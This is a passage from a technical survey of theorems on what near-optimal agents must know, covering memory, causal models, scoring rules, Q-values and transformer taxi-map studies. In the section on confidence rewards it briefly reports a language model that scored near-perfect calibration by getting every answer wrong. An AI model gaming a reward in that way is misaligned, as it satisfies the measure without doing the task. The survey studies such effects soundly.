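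*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* has a similar theorem about different environments. Suppose two environments share a state where the right action differs, every near-optimal policy reaches this state with probability at least ρ, and a wrong action there adds at least g to the agent's loss. Ignoring the discounting of later rewards, if the agent's loss is at most ε in both environments, the distributions of its memory at that state differ by at least 1 − 2ε/(ρg) in total variation distance (0 means identical and 1 means no overlap). With ε = 0.05 and ρ = g = 1, the distance is at least 0.9. If both environments were equally common, an observer who saw only the memory could name the environment correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.

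Its experiment uses a corridor that ends in a fork, with the "up" and "down" controls swapped in half of the episodes. Agents without memory reached the correct end 19 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, because they often dithered at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded 75 to 88 per cent of the time. Once an agent with memory had tried one arm and come back, a simple classifier could predict from its memory whether the controls were swapped with at least 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for agents without memory.

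I don't think this tests the theorem. On the first visit to the fork, no agent has any evidence about the controls, and the classifier did no better than chance. The theorem measures loss against a policy that already knows the controls and so never needs a second visit. No agent could meet the theorem's premise here unless it was told which controls it had. Nayebi's regret avoids this problem because it compares the agent with the best bet given the same history.

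### Separate modules and matching memories

Nayebi derives several further results from the memory theorem, but their names suggest rather more than he proves. The modularity result divides the tests into blocks, such as tests about navigation and tests about people. If a block makes up a share b of the evaluation, the probability of confusing histories that its tests separate is at most 2δ̄/(b·c). The agent's memory must therefore keep the distinctions that each block needs. But it could keep them all mixed together in one store, so the result doesn't show that the memory has separate parts. For a block that makes up 1 per cent of the evaluation, an average regret of 0.01 and m₀ = 0.25, the bound is 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

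A related corollary concerns regimes, which are hidden conditions that reverse the right answer to the same question. An agent with low regret must have different memories in different regimes whenever the regime matters. Nayebi compares variables that track regimes to emotions, which influence many decisions at once, but stresses that the claim is about organization, not feelings. The mathematics requires only that the memories differ when the agent bets, and a general record of recent events would meet that requirement just as well.

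The corollary on agreement between agents is more ambitious. If two agents' regret goes to zero on the same evaluation, an observer could translate either agent's memory exactly into the other's, under two further assumptions. The first is that neither memory makes a distinction that confident bets don't require. The second is that whenever two histories call for different patterns of confident bets, some test calls for opposite bets for the two histories.

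Most of the agreement comes from assuming that the memories are minimal. Forgetting something useful raises an agent's regret, but remembering something useless doesn't, so two excellent agents may store very different extra information. Wentworth's theorem needed a similar assumption about minimal storage. The second assumption also fails if the only difference between two histories is that one justifies a confident bet where the other leaves the odds nearly even.

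Nayebi connects the corollary with evidence that neural networks trained on broad tasks come to resemble one another, and even parts of animal brains. Researchers usually measure this resemblance by checking whether two networks represent the same inputs as similar. An exact translation between memories needn't preserve these similarities, because it may assign the labels in any order. So even with both assumptions, the corollary wouldn't predict the kind of resemblance that researchers have found.

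## Does adapting nearly optimally to changed conditions force a causal model?

The agents in the world-model theorems pursue many goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied an agent with one goal in an environment that changes. They proved that if the agent adapts well to enough changes, it must have learned a causal model, which predicts what happens when somebody alters part of the environment from outside.

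### Exercise and illness

Suppose half of a doctor's patients are physically active. According to the clinic's records, 10 per cent of active patients and 30 per cent of inactive ones have a certain illness. Exercise may prevent the illness, or the illness may stop people from exercising. Both explanations fit the records equally well. But if a health programme got everybody exercising, the share of ill patients would fall from 20 to 10 per cent under the first explanation and stay at 20 per cent under the second.

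A causal model is a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside, and the resulting change in probabilities is a distribution shift.

The health programme is a hard intervention, which forces a variable to take one value. Richens and Everitt allow any local intervention, which replaces each value of a variable with a fixed new value, regardless of the other variables. For example, a local intervention could swap "active" and "inactive". An observer can describe such interventions without knowing the graph. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, which apply one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

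### The exact theorem

The agent makes a single decision, perhaps after observing some variables, and its utility depends on the decision and the environment. It knows which shift has happened but can't retrain afterwards, like a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain drug. An agent that has to work out the shift has a harder task, so it needs at least as much knowledge.

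The theorem is that an observer who knows the agent's optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions can work out the graph and the probabilities for all variables that influence the utility, directly or indirectly. This includes variables the agent never sees. The observer must know the utility function and the list of variables, which must include all common causes. The theorem also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment, and that no single policy is optimal for every possible set of environment probabilities.

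The result holds for "almost all" environments, meaning that an environment drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions require finely tuned parameters. For example, a variable might change the spread of an outcome but not its average, when only the average matters for the decision.

### Finding the point where the decision flips

Suppose the doctor must decide whether to treat patients before testing them. The utility is 1 for treating an ill patient or leaving a healthy one untreated, and 0 otherwise, so the doctor should treat whenever more than half of the patients are ill. The best decision is not to treat whether 10, 20 or 30 per cent are ill, so forcing everybody to exercise, or to stop, reveals nothing about what the doctor knows.

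Mixtures solve this problem. With probability q the programme makes everyone active, and with probability 1 − q an outbreak makes everyone ill. If a share p of patients would be ill under the programme, the overall probability of illness is qp + 1 − q. This equals one half when

q\* = 1/(2(1 − p)).

An optimal doctor treats when q is below q\* and doesn't treat when q is above q\*. The observer varies q to find q\*, the value where the decision changes, and calculates p = 1 − 1/(2q\*).

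If exercise prevents the illness, the decision flips at 5/9 when the programme makes everyone active, which gives p = 0.1. The decision flips at 5/7 when an intervention makes everyone inactive instead, which gives p = 0.3. If the illness stops people from exercising, the decision flips at 5/8 in both cases. The doctor's choices therefore show whether exercise affects the illness. Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* works through an example with the same kind of utility, where the decision also flips at 5/7.

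For more distant causes, the observer works backwards from the utility. Once the observer knows how exercise affects illness, they can change something that affects exercise, such as the price of gym membership, and calculate the change in exercise from the change in illness.

### What a small performance gap allows

Richens and Everitt measure regret as a plain difference in expected utility, with utility scaled from 0 to 1, so their regret is a performance gap. They prove that if this gap is at most ε under every shift, an observer can recover each probability to within γ(ε), where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly for small ε.

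In the example, the wrong decision costs |1 − q/q\*|, so a doctor with a gap of at most ε may flip anywhere between q\*(1 − ε) and q\*(1 + ε). The error in p is then at most

(1 − p)·ε/(1 − ε).

With p = 0.1 and a gap of 0.05, the estimate is off by at most 0.047.

The word "linear" leaves out a constant that can be very large. From the proof, the error in a recovered probability for small ε is about

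ε/(q\*·B),

where B is how much the variable in question changes the advantage of one decision over the other. Treating is better by 1 for an ill patient and worse by 1 for a healthy one, so B is 2 for illness. Exercise matters only through its effect on illness. Treating is worse by 0.8 for active patients and by 0.4 for inactive ones, so B is 0.4. Suppose cheap gym membership makes half of the patients active. With a gap of 0.05, the estimate of that share can be off by about 0.2, even if the observer knows exactly how exercise affects illness.

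A better proof wouldn't remove this problem. A doctor who acts as if the cheap membership made 62.5 per cent of patients active misjudges the share of ill patients by only 2.5 percentage points, and never falls more than 0.05 short of optimal performance, whatever the shift. If the doctor is instead wrong about something one step further back, which changes the use of cheap membership by 20 percentage points, the error can be 62.5 points with the same shortfall. In this example each further link multiplies the possible error by five, so near-optimal performance requires accurate knowledge of distant causes only if the shortfall is extremely small.

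The phrase "almost all" excludes environments where B is exactly zero, but not those where it is tiny. The approximate theorem therefore gives a function r(ε) that shrinks to zero in each of the remaining environments, but no single constant that works for all of them.

The recovered graph may also miss weak causal links, because Richens and Everitt draw an arrow only if the error ranges for two different values of the cause don't overlap. This rule never adds a false arrow, but it can miss effects of order ε. In the example, it is certain to find the arrow from exercise to illness if the gap is below about 0.06. A doctor who ignores exercise, and always acts as if 20 per cent of patients would be ill without the outbreak, has a gap of up to 0.125 on these mixtures. With a gap between these two values, the doctor's choices must depend on exercise, but the rule can still miss the arrow.

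Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. An agent with a causal model whose probabilities are slightly wrong can choose policies that fall short of optimal by an amount at most proportional to the error.

### A simulation with two hidden variables

To test the procedure, Richens and Everitt generated 1,000 random environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The agent had two possible decisions and a random utility function. When the allowed gap was 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the procedure still found the right direction of causation in about 90 per cent of environments. Guessing would have been right half the time. The error in the recovered probabilities appeared to grow more slowly than linearly with the allowed gap.

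This was a fairly easy test. The simulated agents computed the optimal decision and chose at random whenever the other decision was also within the allowed gap. The procedure draws many random values of q and estimates q\* from how often the agent makes each decision. The range of q where mistakes are acceptable extends equally far on both sides of q\*, so random mistakes largely cancel. An agent that always erred on the same side would produce larger errors in the estimate. The simulation also had only two variables, so it couldn't show how errors grow along a chain of causes.

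### New goals need less causal knowledge

An agent that pursues new goals in a fixed environment needn't know which way causation runs between variables at the same moment. Suppose each state of the environment includes whether a patient is active and whether the patient is ill. If the agent knows how likely each combination is after each of its actions, it can plan for any goal about activity and illness. As Richens and colleagues point out, almost any set of these probabilities is compatible with activity affecting illness or with illness affecting activity. The direction matters only when something else changes one of the variables.

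The agent's transition probabilities contain some causal knowledge because they describe the effects of its own actions. Nayebi shows that an agent with low average regret must approximately encode these effects, but the result doesn't identify causal links between parts of the same state.

Conversely, a causal model is enough to find the best decision for any utility function of the same variables. An agent that adapts optimally to every shift while pursuing one goal therefore encodes what it would need to pursue others. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. However, the two theorems cover different tasks, because Richens and Everitt exclude decisions that affect the environment.

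### Decisions that affect the environment, and unannounced shifts

Most control tasks involve such decisions. A self-driving car, for example, affects the traffic it drives through. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the exact theorem to these tasks. It also gives conditions under which one robust agent's choices are enough to work out optimal policies for other agents in the same environment.

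In the earlier workshop version, the observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities. In one example, an AI system controls a sprinkler and knows the month but not whether it will rain. An observer who knew how likely the grass is to be wet for each combination of sprinkler and rain could infer from the system's choices how likely rain is in each month. This is nearly the reverse of the world-model theorem, which recovers the effects of the agent's own actions. Both versions recover the model from optimal policies, and the workshop version leaves near-optimal policies to later work.

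In practice, the agent may not be told what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) shows that an agent with a causal model can keep a joint estimate of the hidden state and the shift, and that a standard family of planning methods still applies. This doesn't show that the agent needs a causal model. Even the exact new probabilities don't always let the agent identify the shift. If a fair coin starts to land heads three times in four, something may be turning half of the tails into heads, or turning all of the tails into heads and half of the original heads into tails.

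*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* proves that if an agent isn't told about a shift, its memory must differ between environments that require different actions, but not between environments that have different dynamics and the same good actions. Another theorem in the paper recovers the transition probabilities from the memory, but it assumes that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of goals that concern only the next state. Those values are already predictions about the next state, so the theorem adds little to what it assumes.

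### Does the premise assume the conclusion?

One can make a similar objection to Richens and Everitt. An agent that does well under every intervention must know what every intervention does, and a causal model is little more than that knowledge. Richens and colleagues give a related warning that interpretability tests that alter a network's activations risk circular reasoning, because requiring good performance under interventions in effect already assumes a causal model.

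Richens and Everitt reply that their premise concerns only the agent's decisions. If they had assumed that the agent could predict every variable under every intervention, the theorem would be trivial, because those predictions are a causal model. The doctor only chooses whether to treat, a choice that depends on a single comparison of expected utilities. It isn't obvious that the effect of gym prices on exercise can be worked out from such choices. They also don't assume that the agent reasons causally. The theorem shows that any method that adapts well must capture the causal structure, which rules out a neural network that succeeds by relying only on other regularities.

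This answers the charge of circularity, but the premise is still very demanding. To check it directly, an evaluator would need to know the best achievable score under every mixture of interventions, which takes a causal model or a huge number of experiments. The theorem is more useful for showing what training can't do. The clinic's records fit both explanations of the illness, so a training method that uses only those records can't produce a doctor who adapts to every shift unless it adds an assumption that favours the right explanation.

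Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to need only part of the causal model, but they don't prove which part. Good behaviour in a single environment guarantees much less. A proof in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), by Bellot, Richens and Everitt, constructs a causal model that matches all of an agent's observed interactions. In that model, an intervention that forces a variable away from the value it would otherwise have had makes the outcome jump to one extreme or the other. Observations without such an intervention can't rule the model out.

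## How does the way near-optimality is measured change what is forced?

Two systems can each fall 1 per cent short of the best achievable score and still meet very different conditions, because one may be scored on how many answers it gets right and the other on how accurate its predictions are. Forecasting a biased coin shows how much the choice of score matters.

### Three ways to score a forecast

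Suppose a coin lands heads with probability P = 0.7 and a forecaster believes this probability is q. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the forecaster calls the side they think is likelier and gets a point if the call is correct. Every q above one half leads to a call of heads and an expected score of 0.7, so beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 are both optimal. Every q below one half leads to a call of tails and an expected score of 0.3. A forecaster whose expected score is less than 0.4 below the optimum must therefore have a q on the correct side of one half, but it can be anywhere on that side.

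Squared error penalizes a forecast q, the stated probability of heads, by (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. If the true probability of heads is P, the expected penalty is P(1 − P) + (q − P)². The best forecast is q = P, so the performance gap is exactly (q − P)². If the gap is at most 0.01, q is within 0.1 of P.

Logarithmic scoring has a penalty of −ln q for heads and −ln(1 − q) for tails, in units called nats. The gap is then

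P·ln(P/q) + (1 − P)·ln((1 − P)/(1 − q)).

The gap is at least 2(q − P)² by Pinsker's inequality, so if it is 0.01 nats, q is within about 0.07 of P. The exact range for q is 0.633 to 0.762.

The difference between 0.1 and 0.07 means little, since the two gaps are in different units. The scores differ more clearly for rare events. If P is one in a thousand, a squared-error gap of 0.01 allows any belief q from 0 to about 10 per cent. A logarithmic gap of 0.01 nats limits q to about 1.4 per cent and excludes zero, because a forecaster who rules out something possible has an infinite expected penalty. But q can still be as low as about two in a hundred million.

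A score is proper if reporting the true probability is optimal, and strictly proper if no other report is. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2024) proves that shrinking the gap to the best expected score forces a forecaster's belief q towards the true probability P exactly when the score is strictly proper. A graph of the best expected score against P shows why. The expected score of a forecaster with belief q lies on the straight line that touches the graph at q, and the gap is the height of the graph above that line at P. For right-or-wrong scoring, the graph is the larger of P and 1 − P, which forms a V. If q and P are on the same side of the V, the line coincides with the graph at P, so the gap is zero even if q differs from P. For the other two scores, the graph curves everywhere, so the gap is positive unless q = P.

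Bao and Takatsu also proved that, for a broad class of strictly proper scores, the error can't shrink faster than the square root of the gap. Squared error and logarithmic scoring achieve this rate.

*Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) describes a result by Zhang that a small logarithmic gap guarantees a small right-or-wrong gap. The converse does not hold, since a forecaster who is 99.9 per cent sure of heads can be optimal under right-or-wrong scoring and still have a logarithmic gap of about 1.5 nats. The world-model theorems recover probabilities from right-or-wrong bets only because they combine many bets with different thresholds.

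### Rewarding a language model for its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained two versions of a language model on questions whose answers were spread over several paragraphs, some of which were missing. One version got a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other also had to state its confidence, and its reward was reduced by the squared error of that confidence. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0 and 62.1 per cent. But the calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, was 0.37 for the first and 0.03 for the second.

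A model with 63 per cent accuracy would have an error of 0.37 if it gave every answer 100 per cent confidence. The first model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. But the probabilities it assigned to the words of its own answers did contain this information. They ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 72 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the second model's stated confidence did. Training had never required the first model to state a confidence, so nothing forced its stated confidence to reflect this information. Neither model was close to perfect accuracy, so the comparison illustrates the theorem but does not test it.

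Squared error alone is no better as a reward, because a model can score well on it without answering anything correctly. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a smaller model trained this way got every question of medium difficulty wrong and stated an average confidence of about 0.5 per cent, which is almost perfect calibration. With correctness added to the reward, accuracy was 63 per cent and the calibration error was 0.04.

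Damani and colleagues prove that their combined reward doesn't have this flaw. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model's stated confidence is also p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is always higher for an answer more likely to be correct. This would no longer hold if the logarithmic penalty replaced squared error. An answer with an even chance of being correct would then receive −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong would receive 0.

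### What one optimal policy reveals

An agent that maximizes a single reward is like the right-or-wrong forecaster in that only its choices count. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much an observer can learn about the world from those choices. Their world has n states and m actions, and the observer starts out treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The agent sees the state and always takes the same action in a given state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. If the reward is a function of the state and is not constant, learning which policy is optimal gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the world.

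The proof first shows that almost every world has a single best policy. The difference in value between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, and such a function is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere. The proof then swaps the effects of two actions, say "left" and "right", in one state. If a policy was best before the swap, the same policy with left and right exchanged in that state is best afterwards, and the new world is just as likely as the old one. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore best in an equal share of worlds, so identifying the best one takes log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

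For 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits. Such a world has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy supplies about a fortieth of a bit for each. No policy of this kind could carry more, since n log₂ m bits are enough to write the whole policy down. The information is about which action is best in each state, and it does not determine the size of most probabilities. The result also assumes that the observer has no prior reason to favour any action. An observer who already knows what a brake does learns less from watching an optimal driver use it.

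Harwood and colleagues treat only exactly optimal policies, and leave open how much information a policy within δ of the optimum must carry. In a small worked example, the information falls much faster than the performance. The world has two states, only one of which gives a reward of 1, and two actions, and the agent is scored only on the state it reaches next. In each state, each action leads to the rewarded state with a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An optimal policy reaches the rewarded state two-thirds of the time on average and carries 2 bits. If the agent instead tosses a coin whenever the two actions' probabilities differ by less than 0.1, which happens in 19 per cent of cases, the policy carries only 1.62 bits, but the average score falls by just 0.7 per cent. For small losses in score, the lost information in this example grows as the square root of the lost score.

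Rate-distortion theory, which studies how few bits can describe something to a given accuracy, is a natural tool for answering this question in general. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) applies it to agents that learn a simplified model of their environment. The paper defines the fewest bits the model must keep to hold the errors it causes in predicted values within a chosen limit, and proves that an agent aiming for such a model has bounded regret. This is a sufficiency result, so it doesn't show that every near-optimal agent needs that many bits.

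In one of their examples, an agent acts in N environments at once, and the nth gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. With 1,000 environments, the agent can ignore the last 500 and lose at most 0.69 of a possible 7.49 in reward per step.

### Competence at every goal

Requiring competence at every goal forces an agent to have far more knowledge, but an imperfect agent may be unable to meet that requirement. Lu and colleagues argue this for agents whose action depends only on the goal and the current state. Suppose such an agent's success probability at some goal is a fraction γ below the best achievable. They construct a longer goal that requires achieving the first one N times, returning to the starting state in between. If the agent does equally badly each time, its success probability on the longer goal is at most (1 − γ)ᴺ of the best achievable. A loss of 1 per cent becomes a loss of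 at least 50 per cent after 69 repetitions and 90 per cent after 230. With enough repetitions, the agent exceeds any permitted loss below 100 per cent.

The argument has a gap, because an agent could respond differently to the longer goal than to the short one. The conclusion still holds, because an agent without memory can't take one action in a state and a different action on its next visit while the goal stays the same. An agent with memory can always achieve a goal that requires exactly this, but an agent without memory always fails, so its failure rate is already 1 at a depth of 2.

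The agents in the theorem of Richens and colleagues can use their whole history, so this doesn't make the theorem's premise impossible to meet. An agent with memory could be optimal at every goal except one and keep the same failure rate at all depths. But the theorem's error bound shrinks to zero as depth grows, so such an agent would have to encode every transition probability exactly. Agents that learn random transitions from finite experience normally can't do that.

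The theorem still holds at each particular depth, but δ will usually rise with n, and the two have opposite effects on the bound. Suppose that each try of a transition costs an agent 1 per cent of its remaining chance of success, so that 1 − δ = 0.99ᴺ after N tries. For P = 0.5, the published bound becomes

√(0.25/(N·0.99ᴺ)).

The bound reaches its minimum of 0.083 at about 100 tries. By 1,000 tries it exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Theorems about average regret are less affected by this problem, since a few hopeless goals hardly change an average.

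### Accurate values instead of good choices

Many agents learn Q-values, which estimate the total reward that will follow from taking an action in a state, with later rewards usually counting for less. Accurate Q-values are sufficient for good choices but not necessary, since adding 100 to every Q-value changes none of the agent's choices. A theorem that assumes accurate Q-values therefore has a stronger premise than one that assumes good performance.

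Even exact values can fit several worlds. Suppose an action has a Q-value of 5 and may lead to rooms A, B and C, which are worth 0, 5 and 10. The action might always lead to B, or it might lead to A half the time and to C the other half. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines two models as value equivalent if they give the same one-step value calculations for a given set of policies and value functions. Letcher and colleagues describe a maze with one exit, where the best achievable value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit. The Q-values can't show which of two equally distant squares an action leads to.

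Checking more policies doesn't always remove the ambiguity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) showed that several models can give the correct value for every possible policy under one reward. These models can differ on anything that never affects the reward, such as the background of an image, but planning with any of them produces an optimal policy for the real environment.

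They also argue that MuZero's training pushes its model towards this kind of equivalence. MuZero is a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model in board games and Atari games. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) compared the model's predictions with the actual returns from MuZero's own behaviour, and found that they were very accurate over short horizons but inaccurate over longer ones. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent, even for the policy that had generated its training data.

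Additional goals can separate worlds that one goal leaves equivalent. For each goal g, the Q-value of action a in state s satisfies

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·M(s′, g),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and M(s′, g) is the reward for reaching s′ plus the discounted value of continuing from there. An observer who knows the agent's Q-values, policy and rewards can calculate every M, which leaves the transition probabilities as the only unknowns. In the example with three rooms, suppose that under a second goal B is worth 10 and the others nothing. The action's Q-value is then 10 if it always leads to B and 0 if it never does. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the two goals together determine all of them.

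Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world with random transitions, as many goals as states are enough for almost every choice of rewards. If the observer knows that every action has a fixed outcome, one goal is enough for almost every reward function, because each state then has a different value and the observer can identify an action's outcome by matching values. The maze is an exception because its reward gives many squares the same value.

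If the errors in the Q-values add up to at most ε across the goals, the error in the recovered probabilities is at most a constant times ε. The constant is large when the goals nearly duplicate each other. In a favourable case, with one goal for reaching each state and a policy that doesn't depend on the goal, the errors in the next-state probabilities add up to at most 4ε/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.041 for ε = 0.01. The bound grows linearly with ε, rather than with its square root, because the premise limits the errors in the values themselves, not the performance lost through them. If every action has a fixed outcome, small enough errors don't affect the recovered probabilities, because the observer only has to pick the right state from a finite list.

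Their experiments recovered good models with fewer goals than the theorems require. In a simulated two-joint robot arm, the agents trained on only four target positions. Their Q-values were poor, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the error of the recovered model was only 0.00012. One likely reason is that the procedure searches for a world in which the Q-values are consistent with one another, so errors that affect neighbouring states in the same way may have little effect on the recovered model. A new policy trained entirely inside the recovered model was nearly optimal at reaching a target speed, even though the original goals were all positions.

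Across different network sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Larger networks may improve both, so this is weak evidence that high reward requires an accurate model. In another simulation, MountainCar, a car must climb out of a valley. One agent trained on positions and another on speeds, and the models recovered from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues see this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But both models were recovered with the same procedure, which could also have caused the error they share.

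### From measure to structure

In the table, ε is the performance gap or the error in the values, in the units of each measure.

| Measure | What it forces | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong score for one forecast | A belief on the correct side of one half | How far the belief is from one half |
| Squared error of one forecast | A belief within √ε of the truth | Beliefs about rare events, by many times their probability |
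| Logarithmic score of one forecast | A belief within √(ε/2) of the truth, and above zero for anything possible | The same, but over a narrower range |
| Exactly optimal reward on one task | The best action in each state, worth n log₂ m bits if all worlds are equally likely | The size of most transition probabilities |
| Nearly optimal reward on one task | No general theorem yet | Choices between nearly equal actions, and knowledge of parts of the world that pay little |
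| One failure rate below 1 for every goal up to depth n | Every transition probability, to within an error of order 1/√n | The relative size of rare transition probabilities |
| Low regret averaged over many bets | Transition probabilities that are accurate on average | Individual transitions |
| Accurate Q-values for one reward | A model that gives the same values | In general, anything that doesn't change those values |
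| Accurate Q-values for enough different goals | Every transition probability, to within a constant times ε | Only differences within that error |

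## When does a small loss of performance allow very different internals?

Suppose one system answers every question correctly, and a second gives the same answers except in situations it has no information about. If each answer scores between 0 and 1, and those situations make up a share ε of all the situations the systems meet, the second system's average score is at most ε below the first's. Any theorem about all systems within ε of the best average score therefore applies to the second system, so no such theorem can show that all these systems have information about those situations.

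The performance a system loses in unfamiliar situations depends on their total probability, not on how many there are. Suppose a pharmacy's help line covers 1,000 medicines, and 99 per cent of questions concern just 40 of them. A system that knows about only those 40 medicines scores within 0.01 of a perfect one, although it knows nothing about the other 96 per cent. If the remaining questions have yes-or-no answers and the system guesses, it loses only 0.005, so a gap of 0.01 would allow it to be ignorant about twice as many questions. In general, if ignorance lowers the score by an average of c per question, a gap of ε allows ignorance about a share ε/c of the questions.

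This system's distance from the ideal depends on how we define D, as it did for the greenhouse vent that always stays open. If D is the share of medicines the system doesn't know, r(0.01) is at least 0.96. If D weights each medicine by how often people ask about it, the same system is 0.01 from the ideal.

The argument assumes that mistakes don't make the system more likely to face unfamiliar situations. That is reasonable for a help line, where one caller's question doesn't depend on the answer the previous caller got. But a delivery robot that takes a wrong turn may end up in a street it has never seen, where it is likely to make another mistake.

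### Errors that compound

Suppose a task has H steps, and at each step an optimal system has a probability p of meeting a situation that our system doesn't understand. If each mistake costs only one step, our system loses a share p of its score. If the first mistake instead leaves it lost for the rest of the task, it is still on track after t steps with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. While pH is small, the share of steps it loses is about

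pH/2.

With p = 0.001, a system that recovers at once loses 0.1 per cent of its score. One that never recovers loses 4.9 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000. A system that never recovers can keep its loss within 1 per cent over 1,000 steps only if p is at most about 0.00002.

The number of lost steps therefore grows as H². This is a familiar problem in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's actions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calls it error compounding, and proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid this growth. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that this growth can occur in an environment with just three states. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a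 steering wheel, errors can grow exponentially with H, even if the expert's demonstrations are arbitrarily long.

A small performance gap allows less ignorance in longer tasks, but it still allows some. Our system behaves exactly like the optimal one until it first meets an unfamiliar situation, so both have the same chance, at most pH, of ever meeting one. If the whole task scores between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed pH however badly the system does afterwards, so p = ε/H always keeps the gap within ε. The system also needs no information about situations that an optimal system never reaches. And if it can recover from mistakes, it can make more of them and still stay within ε.

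### A street map learned from taxi rides

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict the next step in a sequence, such as the next move in a game. They proved that, in a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, a model that allows exactly the legal next steps after every legal sequence generates exactly the sequences that the rules permit.

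Being nearly right doesn't guarantee that a model keeps track of the state of the game. In one example, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states without keeping track of the board.

They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north". One model learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

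All three models predicted a legal next turn almost 100 per cent of the time. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their complete routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. But when two routes led to the same intersection, the models often treated different continuations as legal depending on which route came before. The three models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 on a measure of this consistency, on which the true map scores 1.

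Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The resulting map needed streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional random errors don't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to routes from the true map produced a much more accurate map.

Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with random legal ones. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

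| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest routes | Varied shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so a model trained on them can score well even if it can't continue correctly after one. The random walks included many more kinds of route.

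These results don't contradict the world-model theorem, because the taxi models don't meet its premise. They accept only an origin and a destination, so nobody can give them most of the goals that the premise covers. Every turn in Manhattan has a fixed outcome, so the theorem implies that the map could be recovered perfectly from any agent that met the premise.

### An accurate map that the model sometimes misreads

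Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later found, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, that the random-walk model had a good map after all. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the model's activations at least 90 per cent of the time. At intersections they hadn't used to fit their probe, they could also read off where a street led in 89 per cent of cases.

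The model used this information. Beckmann and colleagues altered its activations to represent a different intersection next to the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model then produced the right move for the new intersection in more than half of the trials.

Researchers traced the illegal moves to a weak signal for the taxi's current position, which let the model confuse one intersection with another. In a test with distant destinations, 8.5 per cent of rides included an illegal move. More than half of these failures happened when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such positions made up 5.4 per cent of the test but only 0.1 per cent of ordinary rides, so failing at all of them would hardly have changed the average for ordinary rides. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of fully legal rides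 from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

So the failures were concentrated where they reduced training performance least, as we would expect from the argument about rare situations. But the model still had its map there and only lacked a reliable way of using it. A theorem about what a system stores would need a different distance D from a theorem about what it reliably uses.

The models trained on shortest and varied shortest routes had much poorer maps. By the same 90 per cent standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections, respectively, from these models' activations. So a model can score almost 100 per cent for legal turns with either a nearly complete map or a very incomplete one. The 2024 study's probe had found the right intersection in 91 per cent of examples from the shortest-route model. That figure is an average over examples, so busy intersections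 count for more, which may explain part of the difference.

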